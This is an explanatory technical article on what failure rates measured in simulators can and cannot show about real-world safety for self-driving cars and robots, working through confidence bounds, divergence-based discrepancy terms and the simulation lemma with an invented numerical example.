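# What failure rates measured in simulation say about real deployment

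## What a simulated failure rate is and why it is used

Developers of self-driving cars and robots test their systems in simulators, programs that imitate the physical world and the vehicles and people in it. A simulator lets them test a system in far more situations than they could stage on a road or in a laboratory, and count how often it fails. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports billions of miles in virtual worlds and nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving system trained at Apple in a simulator named Gigaflow. It reports that the system averaged more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. The other simulated cars ran on the same software.

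How much we can conclude about real roads from such a figure depends on how much the simulated failure rate differs from the real one, and on whether anyone can measure that difference.

### The parts of a simulated test

A simulated test evaluates a policy, the learned or programmed rule that turns what a car or robot senses into actions. The simulator computes the next state of the world from the present state and the policy's action. A scenario distribution sets the probability that each situation is drawn for the test. A failure criterion determines whether each run, one trial of the policy from start to finish, counts as a failure.

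Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) express this in symbols in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*. A run begins in a random state $X_0$. At each time step $t$, the policy picks an action $U_t$, and the simulator draws the next state $X_{t+1}$ from a distribution that depends on $X_t$ and $U_t$. At the end, the criterion gives the run a score $J$ of 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The simulated failure rate is the probability that $J=1$, estimated as $k/n$ when $k$ of $n$ runs fail.

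*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) tests a driving policy on snippets of real traffic from a dataset that Waymo published. Each simulated road user starts where a recorded one started and has 9 seconds to reach the place where that one ended up, without hitting another road user or leaving the road. A scenario counts as solved only if every road user the policy controls does this.

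The number of failures counted can depend heavily on how failure is defined. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and tested them in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They inspected 110 red-light violations by hand and estimated that about 84% happened when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. Their training simulator counted a violation only if the car's outline touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a car that has passed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red, so the same driving can be a violation in CARLA but not in the training simulator.

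In Waymax, a simulator that builds its scenarios from recorded Waymo drives, the Apple policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, or 0.42%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Counting only those five gives a rate of 0.011%, lower by a factor of 37. In 78 of the other collisions, the policy's car was already in a collision when the scenario started, typically with a pedestrian. In the remaining 104, a car controlled by the benchmark did something the policy could not escape, such as swerving straight into its car.

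### From a count to a bound

Ten runs without a failure give an estimate of zero, and nobody would take that as the true rate. An upper confidence bound deals with this. It is a value computed from the trials that lies above the true rate with a stated probability, such as 95%. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, Vincent and colleagues take the largest rate that the data leave plausible:

$$\bar q = \max\{\,q' : \Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ failures in } n \text{ runs at rate } q') \ge \delta\,\}$$

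Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, 5% for a 95% bound. Statisticians know this as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

If the failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ runs with no failures is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $n\ln(1-q)\approx -3$, so for small $q$ the upper bound is $q\approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. One million clean runs therefore put the simulated rate below 3 in a million at 95% confidence. Each failure raises the numerator, to about 4.7 after one and 10.5 after five. The five at-fault collisions in Waymax give a bound of 0.024%, and all 187 collisions give 0.48%.

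The bound assumes that the runs are independent draws from one scenario distribution, so a million runs built from the same thousand situations provide little evidence about other situations. It also assumes that the simulator exactly reproduces the dynamics the robot will meet in use. Vincent and colleagues concede that this second assumption never quite holds, because there is always some sim-to-real gap, their term for any difference between what happens in the simulator and in reality.

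The bound of 3 failures in a million runs applies only to the policy, simulator, scenario distribution and failure criterion used in the test. Ten million runs without a failure would lower the bound to 3 in ten million, but would not reduce the sim-to-real gap.

### Why developers simulate anyway

The rule of three also explains why road testing alone is a poor way to find out whether a car is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the cars never had a fatal crash, they would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

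That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. The fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%. It would need about 11 billion miles, or roughly five centuries of driving, to show with 95% confidence that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it were real. Reported crashes are much more common, so about 1.6 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

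The benchmark has barely changed since. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's public safety data show 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly Kalra and Paddock's figure, though with some serious-injury crashes. But it took ten years after the RAND report to reach that total, and the miles came from a taxi service already open to the public, whereas Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer could show before release.

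Simulated miles cost far less than real ones. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the Gigaflow simulator costs under $5 per million km and simulates 7.2 million km per hour on one eight-GPU machine. At those rates, 275 million miles would cost at most about $2,200 and take less than three days. Gigaflow is cheap partly because it represents the world as positions and outlines, without camera images. Simulators that render realistic images run much more slowly.

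One reply to Kalra and Paddock is that nobody judges a car by its mileage alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, reports work on how much failure-free driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, since no company would put a car on the road without a lot of prior checking. This approach seems more realistic, and simulation is one obvious source of that prior confidence. But the post's author still finds strong claims hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how confident the engineers were to begin with.

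Besides saving money, a simulator can produce events that a fleet rarely meets or should not seek out. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a truck facing the wrong way and an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a real drive and change what the car did, to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding.

### Two ways for the rates to differ

The real rate is the probability of failure per run in deployment. It can differ from the simulated rate because situations occur with different frequencies in deployment than in simulation, or because the same situation has a different outcome. The example below uses a policy that encounters only three kinds of situation. The numbers are invented, and every rate is in failures per million runs.

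| Situation | Share of simulated runs | Share of real runs | Simulated failures per million such runs | Real failures per million such runs | Adds to simulated rate | Simulated outcomes at real shares | Adds to real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car in lane | 90% | 80% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 9% | 18% | 100 | 200 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 1% | 2% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
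| All runs | 100% | 100% | | | 28 | 46 | 104 |

The simulated rate is 28 per million and the real rate is 104. Correcting only the frequencies takes 28 to 46, so 18 of the 76 missing failures come from the mix of situations. The other 58 come from left turns and pedestrians that go worse in reality. In general, if situation $i$ has real share $p_i$ and simulated share $q_i$, and fails with probability $f_i$ in reality and $g_i$ in simulation, then

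$$\text{real} - \text{simulated} = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,g_i + \sum_i p_i\,(f_i - g_i).$$

The split depends on which error is corrected first, though the total does not change. If the outcomes are corrected first, using the simulated shares, they account for 29 of the 76 and the mix accounts for the other 47. The two errors multiply each other in the rare, dangerous rows, so no single split is uniquely correct.

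The mix of situations is the easier part to correct, at least when developers know the real frequencies and can reweight the results to match. Importance sampling is legitimate for the same reason. Developers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weight the results back to the original probabilities. Waymo's safety data show how much the mix can matter for human drivers, whose benchmark rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. To compare fairly, Waymo weights the human rates by where its own cars drive. It cannot do the same for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage records are annual averages.

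There is no useful frequency for weighting simulated encounters with a tornado or an elephant, and no record of how real encounters end. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, objected to AI-generated test worlds: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?"

When a simulator gets the end of a situation wrong, the error can make it harsher or more lenient than reality. The swerving cars in Waymax made the simulator harsher than real traffic. Sisask and colleagues' simulator was at first too lenient, and their early policies took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage until the team added a limit on tyre friction.

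Researchers usually study this second part with paired trials, which run the same situation once in reality and once in simulation. According to Axios, the self-driving company Waabi reports a 99.7% "realism score" from tests of this kind. That score doesn't measure the mix of situations, because pairing holds the situation fixed.

### Three claims a simulated rate might support

The most ambitious claim is that the real rate is below some number, such as the human fatality rate. Supporting it requires an upper bound on how far the real rate exceeds the simulated one. The usual argument adds this bound, called a discrepancy term, to the simulated rate to get an upper bound on the real rate. In the invented example, the term would have to be at least 76 per million, nearly three times the simulated rate, and it could not be determined from the simulator alone.

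A developer may only want to claim that policy A is safer than policy B, which takes a less accurate simulator than estimating either policy's failure rate. If B fails twice as often as A in every row of the table, both in simulation and in reality, the simulated rates for A and B are 28 and 56 and the real ones are 104 and 208. The simulated rates are far too low, but they still rank the policies correctly.

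The ranking fails when one policy exploits a flaw in the simulator and the other does not. In the Tartu simulator, the stop line at a red light covered only the lane entering the intersection, and the policy learned to go round it through the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for the remaining 16% or so of the red-light violations in CARLA. The training simulator did not penalise it, so a policy that used it would have scored at least as well there as one that waited.

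Choosing the best of several policies also weakens the statistics. Vincent and colleagues show that the bound then needs a correction, because each extra candidate is another chance for a lucky run of results. With twenty policies, the simplest correction divides the 5% error among them, which raises the rule-of-three bound after n trials without a failure from about 3/n to about 6/n.

The most modest claim a simulation can support is that a particular failure can happen. One run is enough to suggest this, without a rate or a scenario distribution. Most of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched were harmless, but in 14% of them the policy failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. An engineer can act on that without knowing how often it would occur in Tartu. The run still has to be physically believable and the policy has to have caused the failure. In Waymax,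 only 5 of 187 collisions met both conditions. If a million runs never produce a particular failure, the policy may avoid it or the simulator may be unable to produce it.

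## Bounds that add a discrepancy term to the simulated rate

In the invented example, with 28 simulated and 104 real failures per million runs, the discrepancy term had to be at least 76 per million. Several methods derive such a term from a distance between the simulator and reality. Their bounds are all correct, but for rare failures most are far too high to be useful, and the tighter ones need real failure data.

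### Total variation distance

Let $P$ be the probability distribution of real runs and $Q$ that of simulated runs, where a run includes everything that happens from start to finish. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$TV(P,Q)=\max_A |P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

An event $A$ is any set of runs, such as all runs in which the car brakes hard. The distance is 0 if the simulator matches reality exactly, and 1 if no run that can happen in one can happen in the other. The second form adds up the absolute differences over individual runs $x$ and halves the total, because any excess probability that $P$ has on some runs must be missing on others, and so is counted twice.

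Failure is also an event. If $F$ is the set of failed runs, then $P(F)$ is the real rate and $Q(F)$ is the simulated rate. No event's probability differs by more than the distance, so

$$P(F)\le Q(F)+TV(P,Q).$$

This bound needs no assumptions about the policy or the physics. No tighter bound is possible from the simulated rate and the distance alone, because the real world could be identical to the simulator except that an extra share of runs, equal to the distance, ends in failure.

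This bound can be far too high. In the invented example, following a car in lane makes up 90% of simulated runs and 80% of real ones, and the other two situations make up the difference, so the distance is 0.1. The bound is therefore 28 + 100,000 failures per million, nearly a thousand times the real rate of 104. It is so high because almost all of the distance comes from ordinary runs that end well. Real driving has more left turns and less lane-following, and the total variation distance counts this in the same way as a difference in crashes.

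One response is to ignore everything about a run except whether it failed. Discarding information can never increase the distance (the data processing inequality). *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) uses this to bound the distance between scores by the distance between the whole runs they are computed from. If we keep only failure or success, the distance is the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, 76 per million, and the bound is exact. But we need to know the real rate to calculate that distance.

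Zhao and colleagues assume that the engineer already has an upper limit $\epsilon$ on the distance between whole runs. If that distance is total variation, an event with probability $\beta$ in the simulator has probability at least $\beta-\epsilon$ in reality. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) estimates the distance from data at about 0.129 and uses this as the allowed shift. At that distance, a policy that never fails in simulation is guaranteed to succeed in only 87.1% of real runs. This could be good enough for a robot that sorts boxes, but not for a car. The guarantee no longer holds if the estimated distance is below the true one.

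### Allowing for a shift of size α

Vincent and colleagues compare the simulator and reality by outcomes alone. Their upper confidence bound is valid if the simulator is exact, and they work out what happens to it if the real rate exceeds the simulated one by up to $\alpha$. In general they define $\alpha$ with the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest amount by which the simulated chance of a cost at or below some level exceeds the real chance. For runs that either fail or succeed, this is the real failure rate minus the simulated one. They use a one-sided distance because the bound still holds if reality is safer than the simulator.

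If a simulation happens to produce few failures, the bound computed from it can be lower than the real rate. Let $k_\alpha$ be the smallest number of failures for which the bound is at least the real rate. The bound is then wrong whenever the simulator produces fewer than $k_\alpha$ failures:

$$\delta_{\text{true}}=\Pr(\text{fewer than } k_\alpha \text{ failures in } n \text{ runs at the simulated rate}).$$

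The table applies this formula to a 95% bound, with a simulated rate of one in a million.

| Simulated runs | Real failures per million | Simulated failures needed for a valid bound | Chance that the bound is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 million | 4 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 10 | 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 million | 4 | 30 | below 0.0001% |

In the second row, the simulation has no failures 37% of the time. When this happens, the bound is 3 per million, which is below the real rate of 4. The last row has the same real rate but ten times as many runs, and the bound is almost certain to be wrong. More runs bring the bound closer to the simulated rate, so if that rate is lower than the real one, they make an invalid bound more likely.

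The remedy is to build the shift into the bound. For $k$ failures in $n$ runs, Vincent and colleagues take

$$\bar q(\alpha)=\max\{\,q' : \Pr(\text{at most } k \text{ failures in } n \text{ runs at rate } q'-\alpha)\ge\delta\,\}.$$

The robust bound is the ordinary bound plus $\alpha$. With a million failure-free simulated runs and an $\alpha$ of one in a thousand, it is 1,003 failures per million runs, of which 3 come from the simulation and 1,000 from $\alpha$.

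They tested the robust bound on the Ant, a four-legged robot that exists only in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A run failed if the robot's torso left its normal range of heights. The "real world" was the same simulator with a different amount of randomness in the robot's starting state. They computed bounds with $\alpha$ set to 0, 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, repeated each calculation 1,000 times, and compared the results with a "real" failure rate estimated from 10,000 runs. Whenever the real rate was within $\alpha$ of the simulated one, the bound held at least as often as guaranteed.

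This confirms the algebra, but in a much easier setting than a real deployment. The researchers could run their "real world" 10,000 times, so they knew how large the shift was. They also changed only the starting state and kept the physics the same, so the test covers a different mix of situations but not cases where the same situation ends differently in reality than in simulation. The shifts were several percentage points, tens of thousands of times larger than the failure rates that matter for cars.

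Vincent and colleagues don't give a method for choosing $\alpha$, and they say that specifying it precisely "may be challenging". Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, object that the bound is valid only if the assumed gap is correct, and that a cautious choice loosens it. They also point out that the best simulator for this method is one whose gap from reality equals the assumed gap, which gives little guidance for improving a simulator. Their own method remains valid however bad the simulator is, because it uses only real trials as evidence.

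### How large measured gaps can be

Research on spacecraft docking gives an idea of how large $\alpha$ can get. A neural network trained on synthetic images estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a camera image. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) describes a test that used a method called conformal prediction to draw a region around each estimate, sized on 1,000 fresh synthetic images so that it should contain the true answer 90% of the time. On two sets of real images, the regions for orientation contained the true answer 9–13% and 21–27% of the time, and those for position 14–18% and 33–35%.

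The regions should have missed 10% of the time, but on real images they missed 65% to 91% of the time. To cover this gap, $\alpha$ would have to be between 55 and 81 percentage points. The total variation distance must be at least as large, since an event's probability can't differ between simulation and reality by more than that distance. In one of the real sets, the position regions contained the true answer for 58.4% of the nearest fifth of images but only 0.1% of the farthest fifth, so an $\alpha$ measured at close range would have been far too small at long range.

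These are errors of a perception component on a hard benchmark, and a well-tuned driving simulator could have a much smaller gap. But it would be just as hard to tell how large that gap was. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) calls this failure silent, because the regions still have a plausible size and shape when the guarantee no longer holds. Checking them requires real images with known positions, and there are none from orbit.

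### The domain adaptation bound

Domain adaptation is the study of classifiers that learn from one source of data and then have to work on another. Its best-known bound comes from papers that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and 2010. In the form given by Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, it is

$$R_T(h)\le R_S(h)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\mu^*.$$

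Here $h$ is a classifier from some set $\mathcal H$, and $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ are its error rates on the source and target data. Half the divergence $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal H$, between the pair's disagreement rates on the source and target data. The joint-error term $\mu^*$ is the smallest value of $R_S+R_T$ that any single classifier in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

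To apply this to failure rates, let the source be the simulator and the target be reality. Each classifier predicts from the start of a situation whether the policy will fail in it. A classifier that always predicts "no failure" is wrong exactly when the policy fails, so its source error is the simulated failure rate and its target error is the real one.

The proof takes three steps. Let $h$ be the classifier that always predicts "no failure" and $h^*$ the one with the smallest joint error.

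1. When a real run fails, either $h^*$ is also wrong or $h$ and $h^*$ disagree. The real rate is therefore at most the real error of $h^*$ plus the share of real situations on which they disagree.
2. They disagree on real situations at most $\tfrac12 d$ more often than on simulated ones.
3. On simulated situations, they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, so at most as often as the simulated rate plus the simulated error of $h^*$.

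Adding these up gives the bound.

Developers can estimate the divergence from recordings of real traffic, because they only need to know which situations occur, not how the policy would have done in them. They can't estimate the joint-error term this way. Suppose that pedestrians stepping out from behind vans cause 3,000 failures per million such runs in one possible world and 300,000 in another, and that nothing else differs between the two. The simulator's results and the recordings of which situations occur would be the same in both worlds, so only the outcomes of real runs could distinguish them. Germain and colleagues call such terms non-estimable without labelled data from both simulation and deployment. Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, add that replacing the joint error with an average over a sample doesn't help, because that average also needs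 real labels.

In the invented example, every situation succeeds far more often than it fails, so the best classifier always predicts "no failure", and its joint error is 28 + 104 = 132 per million. If the classifiers can distinguish all three situations, half the divergence is 100,000 per million and the whole bound is 100,160. If $\mathcal H$ contains only "always fails" and "never fails", the two disagree on every situation in both simulation and reality, so the divergence is zero and the bound is 28 + 0 + 132 = 160. This is much closer to the real rate of 104, but the joint error already includes that rate. Without the joint-error term, this bound would be 28, which is below the real rate.

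Germain and colleagues drop the corresponding term from their own bound, assuming it is small. That is reasonable for them because they use the bound to design learning algorithms and can check the results afterwards. A safety claim made before deployment can't be checked this way.

A test on real machinery shows how the assumption can fail. *Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) describes a classifier that detected damage in a hydraulic actuator with 98% accuracy. After engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the same classifier did only slightly better than guessing. Sensor readings from the healthy actuator were very similar before and after the rebuild, but readings from the damaged one were not, so anyone comparing only normal operation would have concluded that little had changed. Cody and colleagues could see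 the difference because they caused the same faults again on a test bench after the rebuild, which gave them 1,822 labelled samples of damage.

Germain and colleagues also prove versions that average over many classifiers, using a framework called PAC-Bayes. Instead of one classifier, they take a weighted collection $\rho$ and draw a member at random for each prediction. For two random members, let $d$ be the chance that they disagree and $e$ the chance that both are wrong. With only two possible answers, a disagreement means exactly one error and a shared mistake means two, so the error rate of a random member is $R=\tfrac12 d+e$. Comparing source and target gives

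$$R_T\le R_S+\tfrac12|d_T-d_S|+|e_T-e_S|.$$

The middle term is an average over pairs of classifiers, so it is never larger than the worst case in Ben-David's bound. But estimating the last term still requires labelled real data. If the classifiers are pedestrian detectors, engineers can count how often they disagree on unlabelled video from real roads, but the count leaves out any pedestrian that all the detectors miss. Detectors trained in the same simulator could easily share such mistakes.

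This difficulty is common. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) sorts learning bounds into 24 groups and marks 16 of them as containing a term that cannot be estimated. It also lists several proofs that adaptation can be impossible without real labels, even if the rule that links inputs to outcomes is the same in simulation and deployment.

### Multiplying instead of adding

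A ratio-type bound multiplies the simulated rate by a factor. If no run is more than $B$ times as likely in reality as in the simulator, then no set of runs is either, so

$$P(F)\le B\cdot Q(F).$$

This bound suits rare failures much better because its allowance for error shrinks with the simulated rate. In the invented example, the ratio of real to simulated frequency is highest for failures with pedestrians, which occur in 10 per million simulated runs and 60 per million real ones. So $B=6$ and the bound is 168 per million, compared with 100,028 from total variation.

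However, a developer could find the 6 only by counting real failures. Recordings of traffic would show that left turns and pedestrian situations are twice as common in reality as in simulation, which suggests $B=2$ and a bound of 56. That would be enough if only the mix of situations differed, since the mix alone raises the rate to 46, but failures are also more likely within those situations in reality, and the real rate is nearly twice the bound.

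Germain and colleagues have a PAC-Bayes bound of this type too:

$$R_T\le \tfrac12 d_T+\beta_q\,e_S^{\,1-1/q}+\eta.$$

The factor $\beta_q$ averages the $q$-th powers of the ratios between real and simulated probabilities, then takes the $q$-th root. As $q$ grows, it approaches the largest ratio $B$. A smaller $q$ makes $\beta_q$ less sensitive to a few extreme ratios, but it loosens the bound for rare failures. With $q=2$, the bound uses the square root of the shared error $e_S$, so an error of one in a million adds at least one in a thousand to the bound, even if the simulator is perfect.

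The term $\eta$ covers cases that occur in reality but never in the simulator. The ratio is infinite for these cases, so the bound uses the worst possible error rate on them. If one real run in 10,000 contains something the simulator cannot produce, $\eta$ can be as high as 100 per million, regardless of the failure rate measured in simulation. Germain and colleagues assume that such cases are few, and tune $\beta_q$ like any other setting of their algorithm instead of measuring it.

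### What a small KL divergence allows

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of ratios on a logarithmic scale:

$$KL(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Even a divergence of 0.01 nats is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.

Suppose that the simulated rate is $q=10^{-6}$ and that the divergence between real and simulated runs is at most 0.01 nats. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the outcomes alone is also at most 0.01, so the real rate $p$ must satisfy

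$$p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le 0.01.$$

At $p=0.00157$, the first term is $0.00157\times\ln 1570\approx0.01155$ and the second is about $-0.00157$, so their sum is almost exactly 0.01. The bound therefore still allows a real rate near 1.6 in 1,000, about 1,600 times the simulated rate. Zhao and colleagues' formula for the worst case under any divergence of this family gives the same number.

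The same divergence that moves a coin from 50% to 57% can thus move a failure rate from one in a million to one in 640. The divergence is an average over real runs, and making failures 1,570 times as likely contributes only $\ln 1570\approx7.4$ nats to that average for each run that fails, while very few runs fail. In this example, the real world has 1,570 times as many failures as the simulator, and every other kind of run is 0.16% less common. To guarantee that the real rate is at most ten times the simulated one, the divergence would have to be below 0.000014 nats, about 700 times smaller.

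Other bounds based on KL are even looser. Wang and Mao prove that the target error is at most the source error plus $\sqrt{2\,KL}$ plus the joint-error term. At a KL of 0.01 nats, the square root alone adds 14 percentage points. They also use a smaller divergence that counts only the differences a given set of classifiers can detect, which reduces the 14 points but leaves the joint-error term.

The next table applies the bounds to the invented example, where the real rate is 104 per million. It treats the simulated rate of 28 as exactly known.

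| Bound | Upper bound, per million | What must be measured in reality | When it is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation over whole runs | 100,028 | How often every kind of run occurs | The distance is much larger than the rate of interest |
| Shift $\alpha$, at its smallest valid value | 104 | A limit on the real failure rate itself | $\alpha$ is a guess |
| Domain adaptation, classifiers that distinguish all situations | 100,160 | Which situations occur, and how they end | Nobody has real outcomes, or the mix of situations differs much |
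| Domain adaptation, constant classifiers only | 160 | How real runs end | Nobody has real outcomes |
| Largest ratio | 168 | How much more often each kind of run and failure occurs | The simulator cannot produce something that really happens |
| KL divergence over whole runs | about 9,200 | The average log ratio over real runs | The divergence is not far below the rate of interest, or the simulator omits something |

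The bounds near 104 all require real outcomes. The bounds based on total variation and KL can be computed mostly from ordinary runs, but they are about 90 to nearly 1,000 times too high.

### Measuring the gap in metres

Another approach compares where the robot goes in simulation and in reality, given the same inputs. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) defines the agreement between two models as a probabilistic bound on the distance between their trajectories. A guarantee for one model can then carry over to the other with only a few new runs.

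Suppose that in 99% of paired trials the real car stays within 1 metre of its simulated counterpart. If the real car hits something, either the simulated car came within 1 metre of it, or the trial belongs to the other 1%. The real collision rate is therefore at most the simulated rate of coming within 1 metre, plus 1%. Near misses are more common than collisions and easier to count in simulation. But the 1% is again a discrepancy term, and only real trials can reduce it.

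Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, 2022) measured a gap of this kind on hardware, one time step at a time. They used a four-legged robot and the Robotarium, a laboratory of small mobile robots at Georgia Tech, and described both with the same model of a vehicle that drives forward and turns. They gave a robot random commands, recorded how far its next state was from the model's prediction, and kept the largest difference, $\Lambda$. If the $N$ samples are independent, with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$ at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of further steps will differ from the prediction by no more than $\Lambda$. For 95% of steps at 95% confidence, 59 samples are enough.

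They then added random disturbances of up to $\Lambda$ to the model and tested their controllers against this noisier simulator. The controllers that passed also worked on the real robots in a variety of randomized scenarios, without any tuning. This is better evidence than the Ant test, because the gap came from measurements and the final check was on hardware. But the guarantee applies only to states and commands drawn in the same way as the samples, and it allows a fraction $\epsilon$ of steps to be off by more than $\Lambda$. The model of the four-legged robot updates ten times a second, so with $\epsilon$ at 5%, about five of the 100 steps in a ten-second run could exceed $\Lambda$, and the guarantee doesn't limit by how much.

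## How errors at each time step add up over a run

Most of the bounds so far compare the simulator with reality over whole runs. Engineers can often check the simulator's prediction for a single time step instead, as Akella and colleagues did. A run has hundreds of steps, so we need to know how the small errors at each step add up.

### The accumulation bound

Let $P(\cdot\mid s,u)$ be the distribution of the next real state when the policy takes action $u$ in state $s$, and $Q(\cdot\mid s,u)$ the simulator's distribution for the same state and action. Suppose that the total variation distance between them is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action. Now start one real and one simulated run in the same state. The two distributions share at least $1-\epsilon$ of their probability, so we can draw the two next states jointly in a way that makes them identical with probability at least $1-\epsilon$.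 While the states are identical, the policy takes the same action in both runs and the argument repeats. After $H$ steps the runs are still identical with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^H$, and identical runs either both fail or both succeed. So

$$|\text{real rate}-\text{simulated rate}|\le 1-(1-\epsilon)^H\le H\epsilon.$$

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. The usual proofs get the linear form by adding up the errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, get the tighter form by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap after each step.

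A 30-second drive at 10 steps a second has 300 steps. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the linear bound allows an error of 0.3 and the tighter one 0.259. A policy that never fails in simulation could fail in about a quarter of real drives, even though the simulator is 99.9% right at every step. Reducing the discrepancy term to the 76 per million of the invented example would require an $\epsilon$ of about one in four million.

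Lobel and Parr use a two-state example to prove that no better bound follows from $\epsilon$ and $H$ alone. In a driving version, the simulated car stays in the state "driving" forever, while the real car moves to "crashed" with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The one-step error is $\epsilon$, and the real failure rate over $H$ steps is exactly $1-(1-\epsilon)^H$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how developers train simulators, not from sharper analysis of the gap.

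Researchers usually state the lemma for rewards, where the error grows faster. If a policy can earn up to one point per step, the expected score at step $t$ can be off by $t\epsilon$, and these errors sum to about $H^2\epsilon/2$, or 45 of the 300 possible points in the example. A failure counts only once per run, so the error in the failure rate grows with $H$, not $H^2$. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward form to bound the loss from training a policy in a simulator and deploying it unchanged. The bound is $2H^2\epsilon$, which would be 180 of the 300 points. In the paper's own test, a robot arm trained this way to push a puck failed all six real trials.

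### Which errors change the failure rate

The accumulation bound assumes that every error can turn a safe run into a failed one. Most errors do much less. Let $g_t(s)$ be the simulated probability that a run in state $s$ at step $t$ ends in failure, with the state recording any failure that has already happened. Consider mixed runs that follow reality for the first $t$ steps and the simulator after that. At $t=0$ the run is fully simulated, at $t=H$ it is fully real, and neighbouring mixtures differ in a single step. Adding up the differences gives an exact formula:

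$$\text{real}-\text{simulated}=\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb E_{\text{real}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid S_t,U_t)-Q(s'\mid S_t,U_t)\big)\,g_{t+1}(s')\Big].$$

*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives the same identity for rewards. Each step's error matters only to the extent that it moves the run to states with a different chance of failure. If the chance of failure never differs by more than 0.001 between states, the 300-step drive has a discrepancy of at most $300\times0.001\times0.001$, or 300 per million instead of 300,000. This might hold on an empty motorway, but in the second before a possible crash, the chance of failure can range from almost 0 to almost 1 across states a metre apart.

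The average in the formula is over the states that the tested policy visits in reality, so simulator errors in other states don't affect it. But developers often fit simulators to data from human drivers or an older policy, which visit different states. Jiang assumes that no state-action pair is much more common under the new policy than in the data, and multiplies the error by the largest ratio between the two frequencies. That ratio is largest for a policy that drives into situations the old one avoided.

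### Errors measured as distances

If the simulator and reality are both deterministic, the total variation distance between their predictions is 1 whenever they differ at all, whether by one millimetre or ten metres, and the accumulation bound is useless. Jiang points out that this is the normal case in deep reinforcement learning, where developers train models to predict a next state close to the true one, and that a small prediction error does not imply a small total variation distance.

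For such models we can add up distances instead. Suppose that each prediction is off by at most $e$, and that the simulator, with the policy driving, stretches the distance between two nearby states by at most a factor $K$ per step. The error after $t+1$ steps is then at most $K$ times the error after $t$ steps, plus $e$, so after $H$ steps it is at most

$$e\,(1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{H-1}).$$

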